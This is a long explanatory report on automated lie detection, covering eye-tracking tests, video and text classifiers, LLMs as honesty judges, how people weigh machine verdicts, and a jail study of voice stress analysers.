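The developers also tested applicants for government jobs in Mexico, for whom a false answer could have consequences. The deceptive group was 71 people who denied recent drug use on EyeDetect and then admitted it during a polygraph test. For the truthful group, the researchers asked 83 other applicants about espionage and sabotage, and assumed that almost none of them were spies or saboteurs. The formula correctly classified about 85% of the deceptive group and 88% of the truthful group.

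These figures are hard to interpret because the two groups answered different questions. The drug users were asked about drugs and either corruption, arms trafficking or terrorism, topics that might provoke unequal reactions even in an honest applicant. The other group's topics, espionage and sabotage, are much more alike. The formula may therefore have picked up differences between the questionnaires. Applicants who were truthful about drugs would have been a better comparison group. Kircher and Raskin also acknowledge that they chose which eye measures to use after looking at the whole sample, so the accuracy estimate may be too high.

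Russ Warner, a member of Converus's management team, told The Intercept that a study of more than 300 laboratory and field subjects had found no significant difference in eye responses between the two settings. The company also claims 90% accuracy for EyeDetect+, which adds traditional polygraph measurements.

### Eye-tracking research beyond EyeDetect

Other researchers have used eye trackers in the concealed information test, which is designed to detect knowledge of a crime. The examinee sees a detail of the crime, such as the stolen object, among similar items. Someone who recognises the detail should react to it differently. The test can wrongly implicate an innocent person who learned the detail from the police or the news.

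*Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph* (2026) compared eye-tracking and polygraph versions of this test in the same participants. Eye-tracking performed numerically better. But the two versions also differed in the number of items, repetitions, presentation and scoring, as the Centre for Forensic Neuroscience points out, so the sensor may not explain the difference.

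An eye tracker needs no contact with the body, which makes it attractive for checkpoints, but people can move their eyes at will. Milosavljević, Panjevac and colleagues (2026), in *Looking to Deceive*, randomly assigned 75 people to be guilty of a mock crime, innocent, or innocent but informed about the crime. They found that deliberate gaze control made the test less able to separate the groups. *Effects of deception on pupils, blinks, fixations, and response times* describes earlier evidence that people move their eyes differently when they hide which card they chose than when they pretend to have chosen another, so a formula trained on one type of lie may miss the other.

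### Classifiers trained on courtroom video

EyeDetect's developers decided in advance what to measure, whereas a video classifier can learn from examples which patterns to use. It is trained much like software for written statements, but the labelled examples are clips, with pictures and sound as well as words. A neural network repeatedly predicts the labels and adjusts its internal weights to reduce its errors. Border systems such as Silent Talker, which iBorderCtrl tried, and AVATAR, an American screening kiosk, also rely on trained classifiers.

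Many researchers train on the Real-life Trial dataset, which contains 121 clips from public courtroom recordings. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, explain that its 61 "deceptive" labels are based on guilty verdicts and its 60 "truthful" ones on acquittals or exonerations. A verdict is weak evidence about a single clip, because guilty defendants also say true things and a wrongly convicted person who truthfully denies the crime is labeled deceptive. Jurors also watch the speaker. If they distrust a certain manner, a classifier could learn to predict their verdicts from that manner and appear to detect lies.

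Miah and colleagues trained the same type of network on these clips and, separately, on 320 laboratory videos in which people truthfully or falsely described someone they liked or disliked. Half the laboratory videos contained lies, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| What the network received | Accuracy, courtroom clips | Accuracy, laboratory videos |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures only | 82% | 54% |
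| Sound only | 61% | 60% |
| Transcript only | 64% | 64% |
| All three | 83% | 60% |

Sound and words each gave nearly the same accuracy in the courtroom as in the laboratory. The network did better on the courtroom clips only because of the pictures, which were almost useless in the laboratory. Perhaps only serious lies show in the face. But the network received whole frames, so it could also have learned to recognise a person, a courtroom or a camera angle. Some people appear in more than one clip. Unless the researchers kept all of each person's clips in either the training set or the test set, the network could score well by recognising people it had already seen. Miah and colleagues warn that such systems may rely on statistical shortcuts. General-purpose multimodal models that received only the video scored between 50% and 52% on both sets.

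The researchers trained a new network for each dataset, so these figures do not measure how well a classifier trained on courtroom clips would work elsewhere. A system at a border would have to classify new people in a new setting without such retraining, which is normally harder. The 83% is also based on only 121 clips, 101 of which were classified correctly.

### Computers that score polygraph charts

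A fixed computer program always gives the same polygraph chart the same score, whereas the six interpreters in Szucko and Kleinmuntz's experiment differed widely over identical charts. But training a program on past examinations requires knowing who lied in them, and nobody has a complete record of that for real screening.

Asonov and colleagues trained a model on 2,094 recordings from real polygraph screenings, using the examiners' conclusions as labels. When critics objected that these conclusions were not ground truth, the developers replied that they had inspected the data and corrected 30 problematic conclusions (1.4% of the recordings) before training the production model. Rereading the charts could catch examiners' careless mistakes but would miss any liar whose chart looked truthful.

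Examiners' labels can give a misleading measure of a model's accuracy. Suppose that examiners are right 80% of the time and a model matches their judgments 90% of the time. If its disagreements are unrelated to their mistakes, the model is right in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of cases, although a test against the examiners' labels would show 90%. If its disagreements fell mainly on the examiners' mistakes, the model would be more accurate than the examiners, but only independent knowledge of who lied could show this.

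Polygraph Next would use remote sensors instead of straps and cuffs, but its machine learning would still need reliable examples of lies and truths.

### New subjects and outside testers

EyeDetect lost little accuracy when its developers moved from one group of mock thieves to another, but it lost far more when they tested US National Security Agency employees about minor security violations. In the first study, with 94 people, EyeDetect's formula caught 73% of the guilty and cleared 88% of the innocent. In a second study, with 60 people, it caught half of the 34 guilty employees and wrongly flagged 5 of the 26 innocent ones. The offence was taking a mobile phone into a secure area, according to a WIRED article republished by ANZ Bluenotes.

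Kircher and Raskin give reasonable explanations for this result. They could not offer rewards for passing, many participants were polygraph examiners who knew that failing had no consequences, and the researchers had to take the employees' word for who was guilty. EyeDetect might therefore still work when a career is at stake, but the result shows that the 83% accuracy in mock-theft experiments can't be used to predict accuracy in a different workforce with a different offence.

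Outside researchers have published little on EyeDetect. WIRED found in 2018 that every peer-reviewed study had come from Converus's scientists or students in their laboratories. Kircher and Raskin wanted other teams to study the test, and the Pentagon has since run its own trials, with mixed results. In 2020, a member of the company's advisory board said he would hesitate to use the test in the field until others had replicated the research on it.

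The manufacturers' own experts took part in the Florida tests of voice products and did little or no better than the independent researchers, so independence alone does not explain the poor results. In those tests, the experts did not have the suspect in front of them or a confession to confirm their verdict. Blinding matters less for EyeDetect because software already does the scoring. Its high accuracy figures, like those of the video classifiers, depend more on who took the test and how the researchers decided who was lying.

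## Automated analysis of what people say

Software that analyses statements uses only the words, typed or transcribed, and ignores the face and voice. It needs no camera or sensor, and police and insurers already have plenty of interview transcripts and written claims. Words also provide some of the better cues to lying.

### Building a text classifier

A developer first needs statements labelled true or false. For an English collection called Hippocorpus, volunteers wrote a story about a memorable event from the previous six months, along with a short summary. Other volunteers received only the summary and invented a story to fit it. Researchers treat the first group's stories as truthful and the second group's as deceptive. In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025) trained classifiers on 4,542 of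 these stories and set aside 505 for testing.

The software then turns each story into numbers. The simplest programs count how often each word or short phrase occurs, or how many words belong to categories such as emotion or time. A statistical formula, like the one in EyeDetect, gives each count a weight. One of the classifiers in the Hippocorpus experiment used 321 such counts. A user can see which words raised the score, but counts of single words ignore word order, so "Ana paid Ben" and "Ben paid Ana" produce identical counts.

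A fine-tuned language model takes more of the context into account. It starts as a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to represent passages as long lists of numbers, called embeddings. The developer then trains it further on the labelled stories to improve its predictions. On Hippocorpus, a fine-tuned model was right about 80% of the time in cross-validation. The researchers repeatedly trained it on nine tenths of the training stories and tested it on the remaining tenth.

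A prompted LLM needs no such training. The user pastes in a statement and asks whether the author is lying, perhaps adding a few labelled examples. Anyone with a chatbot can do this, so it is probably the easiest method for an officer to adopt without testing it first.

The 505 reserved stories were not used to build the classifiers, but they came from the same writing task as the training stories, so a good result on them does not show that the classifiers would work on a burglary suspect's alibi.

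### The average of 3,653 classifiers

Loconte and colleagues reviewed 25 years of this research, covering 289 reports and 6,136 classifiers. The 3,653 classifiers they could pool had an average accuracy of 74.4% (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%). This estimate assumes equal numbers of true and false statements, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. If scores follow a bell curve, 74.4% corresponds to a *d* of about 1.3, compared with 0.3 for the amount of detail alone.

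The classifiers performed poorly when one kind of statement was much more common than the other. When 90% of the statements were of one kind, average accuracy was 83.6%, lower than the 90% a program would have scored by always choosing the common kind.

Results also varied enormously between datasets and research teams. Loconte and colleagues estimated how much several choices mattered when the others were held constant:

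| Choice | Compared with | Difference in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Word categories and similar counts | +1.5 |
| Fine-tuned language models | Simple statistical models | +3.5 |
| LLMs, mostly prompted | Simple statistical models | −1.2 |
| Data from online experiments | Data from offline experiments | +18.5 |
| Researchers assigned people to lie but could not check the statements | Researchers could check the statements | +5.7 |
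| Researchers inferred lies from a proxy such as a verdict | Researchers could check the statements | −5.2 |
| Test on a different dataset | Test within the same dataset | −4.7 |

Accuracy depended far more on where the statements came from than on how sophisticated the software was. Offline experiments include face-to-face interviews, so they are more relevant to police work than online writing tasks. In these experiments, the software's estimated accuracy was only 62%, with a confidence interval of 45% to 76%. Loconte and colleagues suggest that online studies do better because they can collect more training examples, but people typing at home may also lie differently from people answering an interviewer.

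Only 12.46% of reports involved checkable statements, and only 23.96% of the classifiers were tested on an independent dataset. Classifiers lost up to 4.7 points on average on new data, but individual classifiers can lose much more. The review cites studies in which classifiers that could recognise false opinions did no better than chance on false statements about people's plans. The average loss may be small because many of the new datasets were similar to the original ones, such as when both were collections of reviews.

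### How fake reviews inflate the scores

Much of this research has little to do with police interviews. Of the 289 reports, 120 dealt with fake reviews and another 24 with spam emails or text messages. The most popular datasets, known as Opinion Spam, appeared in 74 reports. They combine genuine hotel reviews from sites such as TripAdvisor with false ones written by paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. A classifier can therefore score well by learning to tell hotel guests from paid writers, without learning anything about lying.

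Soldner, Kleinberg and Johnson (2022), in *Confounds and overestimations in fake review detection*, measured this effect with smartphone reviews. They asked some participants to review phones they owned, either honestly or dishonestly, and others to write false reviews of phones they did not own. They also collected Amazon reviews from verified buyers, matching the phones and star ratings as closely as they could. They trained the same kind of classifier on different combinations of these reviews and tested positive and negative reviews separately.

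| Differences between the true and false reviews | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Honesty only | 60–70% |
| Honesty and ownership of the phone | 66–74% |
| Honesty and source of the review | 84–87% |
| Honesty, ownership and source | 88% |

Accuracy was much higher when the true and false reviews also came from different sources than when they differed only in truthfulness. Miah and colleagues found a similar gap with a much newer model, the LLM Llama 3.1, which they fine-tuned separately for each dataset. It correctly classified 92% of the Opinion Spam reviews, but only 73% of the reviews in a dataset where phone owners had written both the true and the false ones.

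### Is there a ceiling at 75%?

Loconte and colleagues argue that lie detection from words has reached a ceiling of 70 to 75% accuracy. Their main evidence is that very different methods achieve similar accuracy. In manual content analysis, trained people score a transcript for details thought to be typical of real memories. The best-known versions, Criteria-Based Content Analysis and Reality Monitoring, average about 70%. Interviews designed to make lying mentally harder reach 71%, compared with 56% for standard interviews. If checklists and neural networks perform similarly, the words may not contain enough information to do better.

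That is plausible, but the pooled average doesn't establish an upper limit. It includes poor classifiers as well as good ones, so it could stay near 74% even if the best reached 90%. The manual figures may also be too high, because researchers often tested the methods on the same small samples they had used to develop them. A better test would be to freeze a classifier, as the review recommends, then collect new statements whose truth can be checked and see whether it repeatedly beats 75%.

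Its main searches took place in March 2025, and one reviewer added the rest of that year's publications in January 2026. A more recent classifier, from *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026), reached 78% on the 505 Hippocorpus stories reserved for testing. This is slightly above the supposed ceiling, but those stories come from the same collection as the training data, so the result does not show that classifiers can exceed the ceiling on independent data.

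Newer LLMs might detect lies better than the models in the benchmarks below, which included GPT-4o, from 2024. The best models of late 2026 are far more capable. Greater capability should help when a lie contradicts known facts or another part of the account. It would help less with a consistent, plausible lie, because the words may contain no sign that it is false.

### LLMs as judges of honesty

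Miah and colleagues gave several LLMs the courtroom clips and laboratory videos described earlier, as well as the Opinion Spam reviews. GPT-4o worked from the text alone, first without any examples and then with up to ten labelled ones:

| Material | No examples | Best result with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Courtroom transcripts | 68% | 80% |
| Laboratory transcripts | 52% | 56% |
| Hotel reviews | 59% | 75% |

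The 80% figure comes from the small courtroom set with its doubtful labels. On the better-labelled laboratory transcripts, GPT-4o was barely better than guessing. On the hotel reviews, it did better when the examples resembled the review being judged. Miah and colleagues suspect the examples helped LLMs pick up peculiarities of that dataset.

Adding video to the transcript did not help much. Two general-purpose video models scored about 64% on the courtroom clips and between 50% and 53% on the laboratory videos. One model's summary of a clip included "minimal hand gestures", although human annotators had recorded complex hand movements. Both models could easily miss brief movements, because one was trained on video at two frames per second and the other processed about 16 frames per clip.

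As with the video classifiers, the training data and labelled examples came from the same dataset as the test data, so the benchmark does not show how well these systems work on material from other datasets.

Miah and colleagues also asked the LLMs to explain their verdicts, which did not consistently improve accuracy. Llama 3.1 cited vagueness when it classified 16 laboratory statements as lies, but 11 of them were true. When a truthful speaker praised a roommate, an LLM described the affection as "overly rehearsed and insincere". Such an explanation could sound convincing to an investigator who already distrusted the speaker.

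### Lying about what one believes

An LLM can easily confuse lying with being wrong. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) separated the two by asking participants to argue for claims that might be true or false, such as that camels store water in their humps. Participants also reported what they believed. The researchers counted an argument as deceptive if it contradicted the participant's own belief, even if the claim was true.

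One writer argued for the camel claim without believing it and called the correct explanation, that the humps contain fat, a misconception. Mistral, a small LLM, classified the text as not deceptive, with the explanation that the author was "stating a fact". The claim was false, and the model had no access to what the writer believed.

Velutharambath and colleagues tested word-based classifiers, fine-tuned language models and prompted LLMs on these arguments in German and English. All performed close to chance, and none of the language cues they measured had a statistically significant link to lying. Excluding one prompt that labelled everything deceptive, the best prompts for the smaller LLMs scored between 0.53 and 0.57 on a measure where guessing scores about 0.5. Larger models, including GPT-4o, did not do notably better.

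However, the wording of the prompt changed the kind of error the LLMs made. With a simple prompt, they classified most of the arguments as truthful. When prompted to reason step by step, the smaller models classified many more as deceptive. Changing a prompt can therefore have the same effect as moving the threshold on a polygraph, although an officer who rewords the prompt might not realise it.

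These results count against a universal language of lying, but they are less informative about invented alibis. The writers had little at stake, and an argument about camels contains few personal memories. Someone lying about how they spent an evening has to invent more, which may give a classifier more to detect.

### Other languages and partly true accounts

About 82% of the reports in the review used only English data, but cues to deception can reverse across cultures. Velutharambath and colleagues cite research in which liars from individualistic cultures used "I" less than truthful people, while liars from collectivist cultures used it more. A classifier that treats frequent use of "I" as a sign of honesty would therefore have the cue reversed for some groups.

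People speaking a second language may give simpler and less detailed accounts because speaking it takes effort, and these accounts can resemble lies. This is a serious risk in asylum and border interviews, where an honest person might have to use a language they speak poorly.

Changing the topic can disrupt automated deception detection as much as changing the language. Velutharambath and colleagues compared several English datasets and found that a software measure of "authentic" language was associated with truth in opinions but with deception in personal stories. Their belief experiments produced similarly poor results in German and English, so translation alone does not explain the failure.

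Most studies also use complete fabrications, whereas everyday lies are often small changes to a true story. Of the 289 reports, 184 used fabrications, while only five focused on lies embedded in otherwise truthful accounts and two on concealment or omission.

Suppose a suspect describes a real dinner in detail but says it ended an hour later than it did. Nearly everything in the statement is true, including the sights and conversations that classifiers tend to associate with honesty, so a score for the whole statement would mostly reflect the true parts. If the suspect instead leaves out a meeting after dinner, the statement contains no false words to detect. A phone record or restaurant receipt could still expose either lie.

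### Liars who polish their accounts with an LLM

An LLM can now rewrite a false account before anyone assesses it. Kleinberg and colleagues had one rewrite the false Hippocorpus stories to seem truthful. Accuracy fell to 51%, close to chance, when the LLM tailored the stories to the classifier, but remained between 63% and 78% when it did not.

The researchers found a similar weakness in human judges. Earlier experiments had shown that people can classify 65 to 70% of statements correctly when they rate only the amount of detail, compared with about 50 to 52% when asked directly whether a statement is deceptive. Rewriting the stories with human judges in mind removed this advantage.

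Pfründer and colleagues compared how well people and an LLM could rewrite stories to mislead a classifier. Both could try up to ten times and saw the classifier's score after each attempt. The LLM got 90.6% of the lies past the classifier, and people got 52.7% past it. A suspect would rarely see the score, so the LLM's first-attempt success rate of 53.8% is a better guide to what might happen in practice. The test was demanding for the LLM even so, because the researchers had chosen only lies that the classifier had flagged with at least 80% confidence.

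Ordinary paraphrasing may matter more to police. When the researchers asked the LLM simply to reword the stories, without mentioning deception, 35.4% of these lies passed as truthful. Interpreters translate what witnesses say, and officers often summarize it in their own words, so a classifier might respond to the interpreter's or officer's style as much as to the witness's. Paraphrasing made fewer than 1% of the true stories look like lies. But human participants who tried to make true stories look false succeeded about half the time, so the person who edits a statement can affect its score in either direction.

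Detecting LLM use would not solve the problem, because honest people also use LLMs to improve their writing, particularly in a foreign language. A recorded interview makes it harder to submit polished text, although a suspect could still memorise a prepared account.

### What 74% means for one suspect

Loconte and colleagues argue that classifiers are nevertheless the best available method for judging from someone's words whether they are lying. On average, classifiers are much more accurate than unaided people, who are right 54% of the time. They match manual content analysis without needing trained coders for every transcript, and they can process large numbers of statements. People who override an accurate classifier also tend to make its results worse. The review recommends simple, explainable models for serious decisions, and suggests that software could find relevant details in a statement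 instead of issuing a verdict.

Comparing classifiers with people is somewhat unfair, because a classifier usually learns from hundreds of labelled examples of the same task, whereas the people in most experiments receive none. People reached 65 to 70% accuracy by rating detail, which suggests that a simple rule can remove much of the difference. A classifier may still be the better choice for sorting thousands of reviews, where a single mistake does little harm, but in a suspect's case it matters how much a single result proves.

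Loconte and colleagues pooled overall accuracy, without separate figures for sensitivity and specificity. If both were 74.4%, the classifier would flag about 26 of every 100 truthful people and pass about 26 of every 100 liars. The effect of one flag is easiest to see in odds, meaning the chance that the person is lying divided by the chance that they are not:

odds after a flag = odds before × 0.744 / 0.256 ≈ odds before × 2.9

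A pass divides the odds by the same number. The result depends heavily on how likely the suspect was to be lying before the test:

| Chance of lying before the test | Chance after a flag | Chance after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24% | 4% |
| 20% | 42% | 8% |
| 50% | 74% | 26% |
| 80% | 92% | 58% |

If other evidence suggests a 20% chance that a suspect is lying, the suspect is still more likely to be truthful after the classifier flags them. If it suggests an 80% chance, the suspect is still more likely to be lying after a pass. These figures assume that the classifier works as well on the suspect as it did in research. If its accuracy drops by 4.7 points, a flag multiplies the odds of lying by only 2.3, and the first suspect's chance of lying after a flag falls from the 42% in the table to 37%.

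Running the same statement through a second, similar classifier would add little, because both are likely to make the same mistakes. The calculation also requires the initial estimate to come from other evidence. If an officer suspects someone because their account is vague, and the classifier flags it for the same vagueness, treating the flag as confirmation counts one weak cue twice.

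## How people act on a machine's verdict

The usual safeguard against a classifier's errors is to leave the final decision to a person, who may have relevant knowledge that the software lacks. Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020), in *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, give the example of a traveller who plans to take the London Underground from Stansted Airport. The Underground does not go there, so anyone who knows London would be suspicious, but a program that counts words would not detect the problem. Most experiments on whether people catch a lie detector's mistakes have used online volunteers.

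### Overruling a model that was right 69% of the time

Kleinberg and Verschuere collected 1,640 statements about people's plans for the coming week. The liars described an activity borrowed from another participant. The researchers trained a classifier on 80% of the statements and had it score the rest. Then 586 online judges each read five of the statements it had scored and rated them on a slider from 0 (certainly truthful) to 100 (certainly deceptive). The judges earned £1.25, plus 25p for each correct judgment.

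Some judges worked alone. For others, the slider started at the model's score, and they could move it either freely or by at most 10 points. About three people rated each statement under each set of rules, and the researchers averaged their ratings.

| Who decided | Lies flagged | Truths passed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 76% | 60% | 69% |
| People alone | 24% | 78% | 50% |
| People free to overrule the model | 25% | 76% | 51% |
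| People limited to 10 points | 60% | 74% | 67% |

People who could overrule the model did no better than people who never saw its score. They corrected 54% of its mistakes but also overturned 53% of its correct verdicts, about the rates expected from random guessing.

The 10-point limit had a milder effect. These judges also leaned towards believing people, so they missed more lies and accused fewer truthful writers, much as if the threshold had been more lenient. The accuracy index, which does not depend on the threshold, was 0.74, against 0.75 for the model alone. When judges could overrule the model freely, the index fell to 0.49, so the final ratings no longer contained any of the model's information.

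The results give little support to the idea that an agency should let software decide the clear cases and send only the doubtful ones to a person. On the 101 statements that the model scored between 45% and 55%, it was right 56% of the time, while people who were free to overrule it were right 49% of the time. With so few statements, neither figure is clearly different from chance.

However, the judges had almost nothing to check the statements against. They could not tell, for example, whether a wedding that a stranger planned to attend was real. The experiment shows that people add nothing to the machine's verdict when they have only the same words to go on. An investigator with phone records is better able to judge whether a statement is true.

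### Accusations with and without an algorithm

Most people dislike calling someone a liar. *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an algorithm changes this. Some participants described true and false weekend plans and could earn £2 if a reader believed the false one. A fine-tuned language model classified 67% of the statements correctly. It flagged 81% of the false statements as lies, but also 47% of the true ones.

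The researchers then recruited 2,040 online judges, who read one statement each. The judges knew that half the statements were lies, that a correct answer would earn them 50p, and that an accusation could cost the writer a bonus. One group had no algorithm, a second automatically saw its verdict, a third could buy the verdict for 5p, and a fourth could ask for it but never received it. The researchers told those offered the algorithm that it did better than people on average, but not how accurate it was.

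Each group had 510 judges, and the reported percentages correspond to these counts:

| Group | Accusations | Correct | False | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 98 (19%) | 40 | 58 | 46% |
| Verdict shown to everyone | 155 (30%) | 94 | 61 | 56% |
| Verdict available for 5p | 162 (32%) | 83 | 79 | 51% |
| Algorithm alone | 326 (64%) | 206 | 120 | 67% |

When everyone saw the verdict, correct accusations more than doubled and false ones hardly increased. The judges made about half as many false accusations as the algorithm would have made alone. In that sense, keeping people in charge protected truthful writers. But the judges showed no clear skill in choosing which flags to reject. 61% of their accusations were right, compared with 63% of the algorithm's flags. They accused fewer people, and so missed more than half of the lies the algorithm would have caught.

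Only 31% of the judges who could buy the verdict did so, but they accused the writer in 85% of the cases that the algorithm flagged, compared with 40% for judges who saw the verdict automatically. Suspicious people may be more likely to ask for a verdict, but that does not seem to be the main reason for the difference. Judges who asked but did not receive a verdict accused 28% of writers, while those who asked and received one accused 58%.

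Rejecting a flag is not always a mistake, even if it lowers accuracy. Suppose that *p* is the chance that a flagged statement is a lie, and that a judge considers a false accusation *C* times as bad as a missed lie. An accusation is then worthwhile only if

*p* / (1 − *p*) > *C*

For this algorithm, *p* was 0.63, so the left side is about 1.7. A judge who considers a false accusation twice as bad as a missed lie, and who knows nothing else about the case, should therefore reject every flag. This could justify some of the reluctance that von Schenk and colleagues observed, but not the result of the earlier experiment, where people who could freely overrule the machine lost the ability to tell lies from truths at any threshold.

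### Do people reject confident accusations?

People might trust a machine more, and with better reason, if it were more accurate and showed how confident it was. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, tested this with an invented AI whose accuracy was 54% for some participants and 89% for others. The 373 people in the analysis each judged ten accounts of events such as operations and car accidents, in which the liars had mixed false details into true stories. Participants received £1.80 whether or not they judged correctly.

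On a 100-point scale, participants moved the AI's accusations an average of 19 points towards truthful, but its verdicts of truthfulness only 5 points towards deceptive. The more confident the accusation, the further they moved it towards truthful.

The scale may explain some of this pattern. A participant who ignored the AI and rated every account 55, just on the truthful side, would still be 10 points from a hesitant accusation at 45 and 50 points from a confident one at 5. The loss of accuracy is harder to attribute to the scale. The better AI had an accuracy index of 0.90, but the people using it reached only 0.76. With the poor AI, people scored 0.57 and the AI 0.54, which is not a significant difference.

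Overconfidence probably contributed. On average, participants rated their own performance slightly higher than that of the 89%-accurate AI, even though all of them had correctly recalled its accuracy. Those who thought they were better also tended to move further from its verdicts. Loconte and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which found that combining people with AI tends to help when the people are better at the task and to hurt when the AI is better, as it usually is at judging honesty from words alone.

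### When people follow a wrong verdict

The opposite failure is automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2025) cites a study by Dijkstra (1999) in which 79% of participants agreed with an expert system's incorrect opinion on a legal task.

Hiding a machine's accuracy makes this more likely. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) used transcripts from a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two of them are lying. Participants made their own guess, then saw an AI's guess and could switch. The researchers selected transcripts so that different AI advisers were right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

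The best AI adviser helped people whether or not they knew how accurate it was. The worst made people less accurate than they were alone, but only when they did not know how accurate it was. They had expected AI to perform better than this adviser did, and they relied on it less once they saw its accuracy.

Each adviser had its own set of five transcripts, and people guessing on their own did worse than chance on the set that the AI had mostly got wrong. This suggests that some liars fool both people and software. If so, people checking the software's verdicts will miss the errors they are supposed to catch. Five transcripts are too few to show how common this is.

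Disclosing a tool's accuracy also helps only if the figure is right for the people being tested. An officer who believes the 98% accuracy that the CVSA's manufacturer advertises has more reason to defer to the device than one who knows nothing about its accuracy.

The timing of a machine's verdict also matters. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy showed 597 people clips from *Golden Balls*, a British game show in which two contestants talk and then secretly choose to split a prize or try to steal it. Nearly all promise to split, but 46% choose to steal. Each participant watched 20 clips and estimated the chance that the contestant would steal, and could earn a $5 bonus for accuracy. For four of the clips, participants also saw an algorithm's prediction, either before or after watching. Three of the four predictions were correct, but participants did not know this.

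| Participants' responses | No prediction shown | Shown before the clip | Shown after the clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of stealing, contestants predicted to split | 37% | 27% | 36% |
| Estimated chance of stealing, contestants predicted to steal | 44% | 65% | 53% |
| Correct answers, contestants predicted to steal | 41% | 61% | 47% |

Participants relied on the prediction much more when they saw it first. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy attribute this to confirmation bias, in which people who already have an answer look for evidence that supports it. Accuracy rose because most of the predictions were right, but a wrong prediction would presumably mislead people more if they saw it first. The algorithm used contestants' age, so a viewer who trusted it could distrust someone partly because of their age.

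### Experiments with police officers

Jensen, Lowry and colleagues (2010), in *Technology dominance in complex decision making*, gave a computer aid to students and law enforcement professionals who were judging recorded interviews with high-stakes lies. Both groups became more accurate, which is more encouraging than the results with online volunteers. But both often disregarded the aid's advice, and the professionals relied on it less than the students did. When the aid contradicted them, many professionals did not open its explanation.

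That is a problem for the idea that explanations will keep human oversight effective, since an explanation matters most when the officer and the software disagree. Elkins, Dunbar and colleagues (2013) are more pessimistic about the evidence. In *Are Users Threatened by Credibility Assessment Systems?*, they write that expert users had not become more accurate even as the systems improved, and suggest that experts may feel threatened by conflicting advice and ignore it to protect their self-image.

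People can become more willing to accept a machine's advice when they contribute to it. In Jensen, Lowry and Jenkins's *Effects of Automated and Participative Decision Support in Computer-Aided Credibility Assessment* (2011), users entered their own impressions of the speaker, and a decision aid combined these with an automatic analysis of language. Users then accepted the aid's recommendations more readily, but neither the recommendations nor the users' judgments became more accurate. An officer using such a system could easily mistake a score based partly on their own hunch for independent support.

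### A score as one input among several

In these experiments, the weight people gave a verdict depended heavily on whether they had asked for it, when they saw it, and whether following it meant accusing someone, none of which shows whether the verdict is correct. An agency's promise that a score will be only one input among several is therefore a poor guide to how much weight it will carry.

Changing the order of work doesn't fully solve the problem. If officers see the score first, it can influence how they interpret everything else. If they record their own view first, a supervisor can see how much the score changed it, but the officers may ignore an accurate score. A fixed formula, such as the odds calculation for text classifiers, would give the score a consistent weight, but it would require reliable error rates for the people and lies in question, which agencies seldom have.

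The right amount of trust also depends on how common lying is. Suppose 10 of 1,000 travellers are lying and a border agency uses a tool with the same error rates as von Schenk and colleagues' algorithm. The tool would flag about 8 liars and 466 truthful people. If officers accepted 40% of the flags, as the judges who saw the verdict automatically did, they would accuse about 3 liars and 187 truthful travellers. If they accepted 85%, as the judges who paid for the verdict did, they would accuse about 7 liars and 396 truthful travellers. Rejecting flags lowered accuracy in the experiments, but at such a border it would be the right decision nearly every time.

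### Can volunteers stand in for officers?

The poor judgment and overconfidence seen in volunteers are likely to carry over to police work. Police1, an American trade publication for police, acknowledges that most officers think they are good at spotting lies but do no better than the average citizen. The students and professionals in the 2010 experiment also used the aid in broadly similar ways.

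The volunteers' reluctance to accuse may not carry over to police interrogators. Volunteers without an algorithm accused only 19% of writers, even though they knew that half the statements were lies, and the same reluctance is the main reason that volunteers with an algorithm rejected so many of its flags. An interrogator trained to presume guilt might instead accept a flag that confirms a suspicion and dismiss a pass as a machine error. An officer might also go along with the software for fear of being blamed for releasing someone it had flagged, a risk that a volunteer paid £2 for a few minutes' work did not face.

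None of these experiments involved jurors or gave participants a real case file. A test closer to real police work would give officers complete files from solved cases, with a realistically small share of people who lied, and randomly vary whether the files included a correct score, a wrong one or none. Comparing the officers' decisions would show whether the other evidence helps them recognise a wrong score, or whether the score changes how they interpret that evidence.

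## Field tests and live use in a jail, a benefits office and staff vetting

Field tests usually lack reliable ground truth, but a urine sample can contradict a denial of drug use. *Assessing the Validity of Voice Stress Analysis Tools in a Jail Setting* (Damphousse, Pointon and colleagues, 2007) tested the two voice products from the Florida experiments, CVSA and LVA, on newly arrested men in Oklahoma and checked the men's answers about drug use against urine tests.

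### Drug questions in the Oklahoma County jail

In February and March 2006, the researchers randomly picked 356 men who had entered the jail within the previous two days. Of these, 331 agreed to an interview and 319 also gave a urine sample, in return for a candy bar. The interviewers asked whether they had used marijuana in the past 30 days, or cocaine, heroin, methamphetamine or the hallucinogen PCP in the past 72 hours. The men learned the questions in advance so they had time to remember. Two thirds tested positive for at least one drug.

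The interviewers had taken each company's six-day course, and both companies approved the questions. The only available room was too small for two interviews at once, so the team used CVSA for the first half of the study and LVA for the second. The interviewers read the output without knowing the urine test results, and they waited two months to do so, so that they could no longer connect a file with a man who had seemed intoxicated. Trainers from the two companies read the same output separately, also without knowing the test results.

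Averaged over the five drugs, the programs flagged 15% of the lies and 8.5% of the truthful answers. LVA flagged 21% of the lies and CVSA 8%. *Voice Stress Analysis* (2008), a summary from the National Institute of Justice, the American agency that funded the study, gives an overall accuracy of about 50%, the same as a coin toss.

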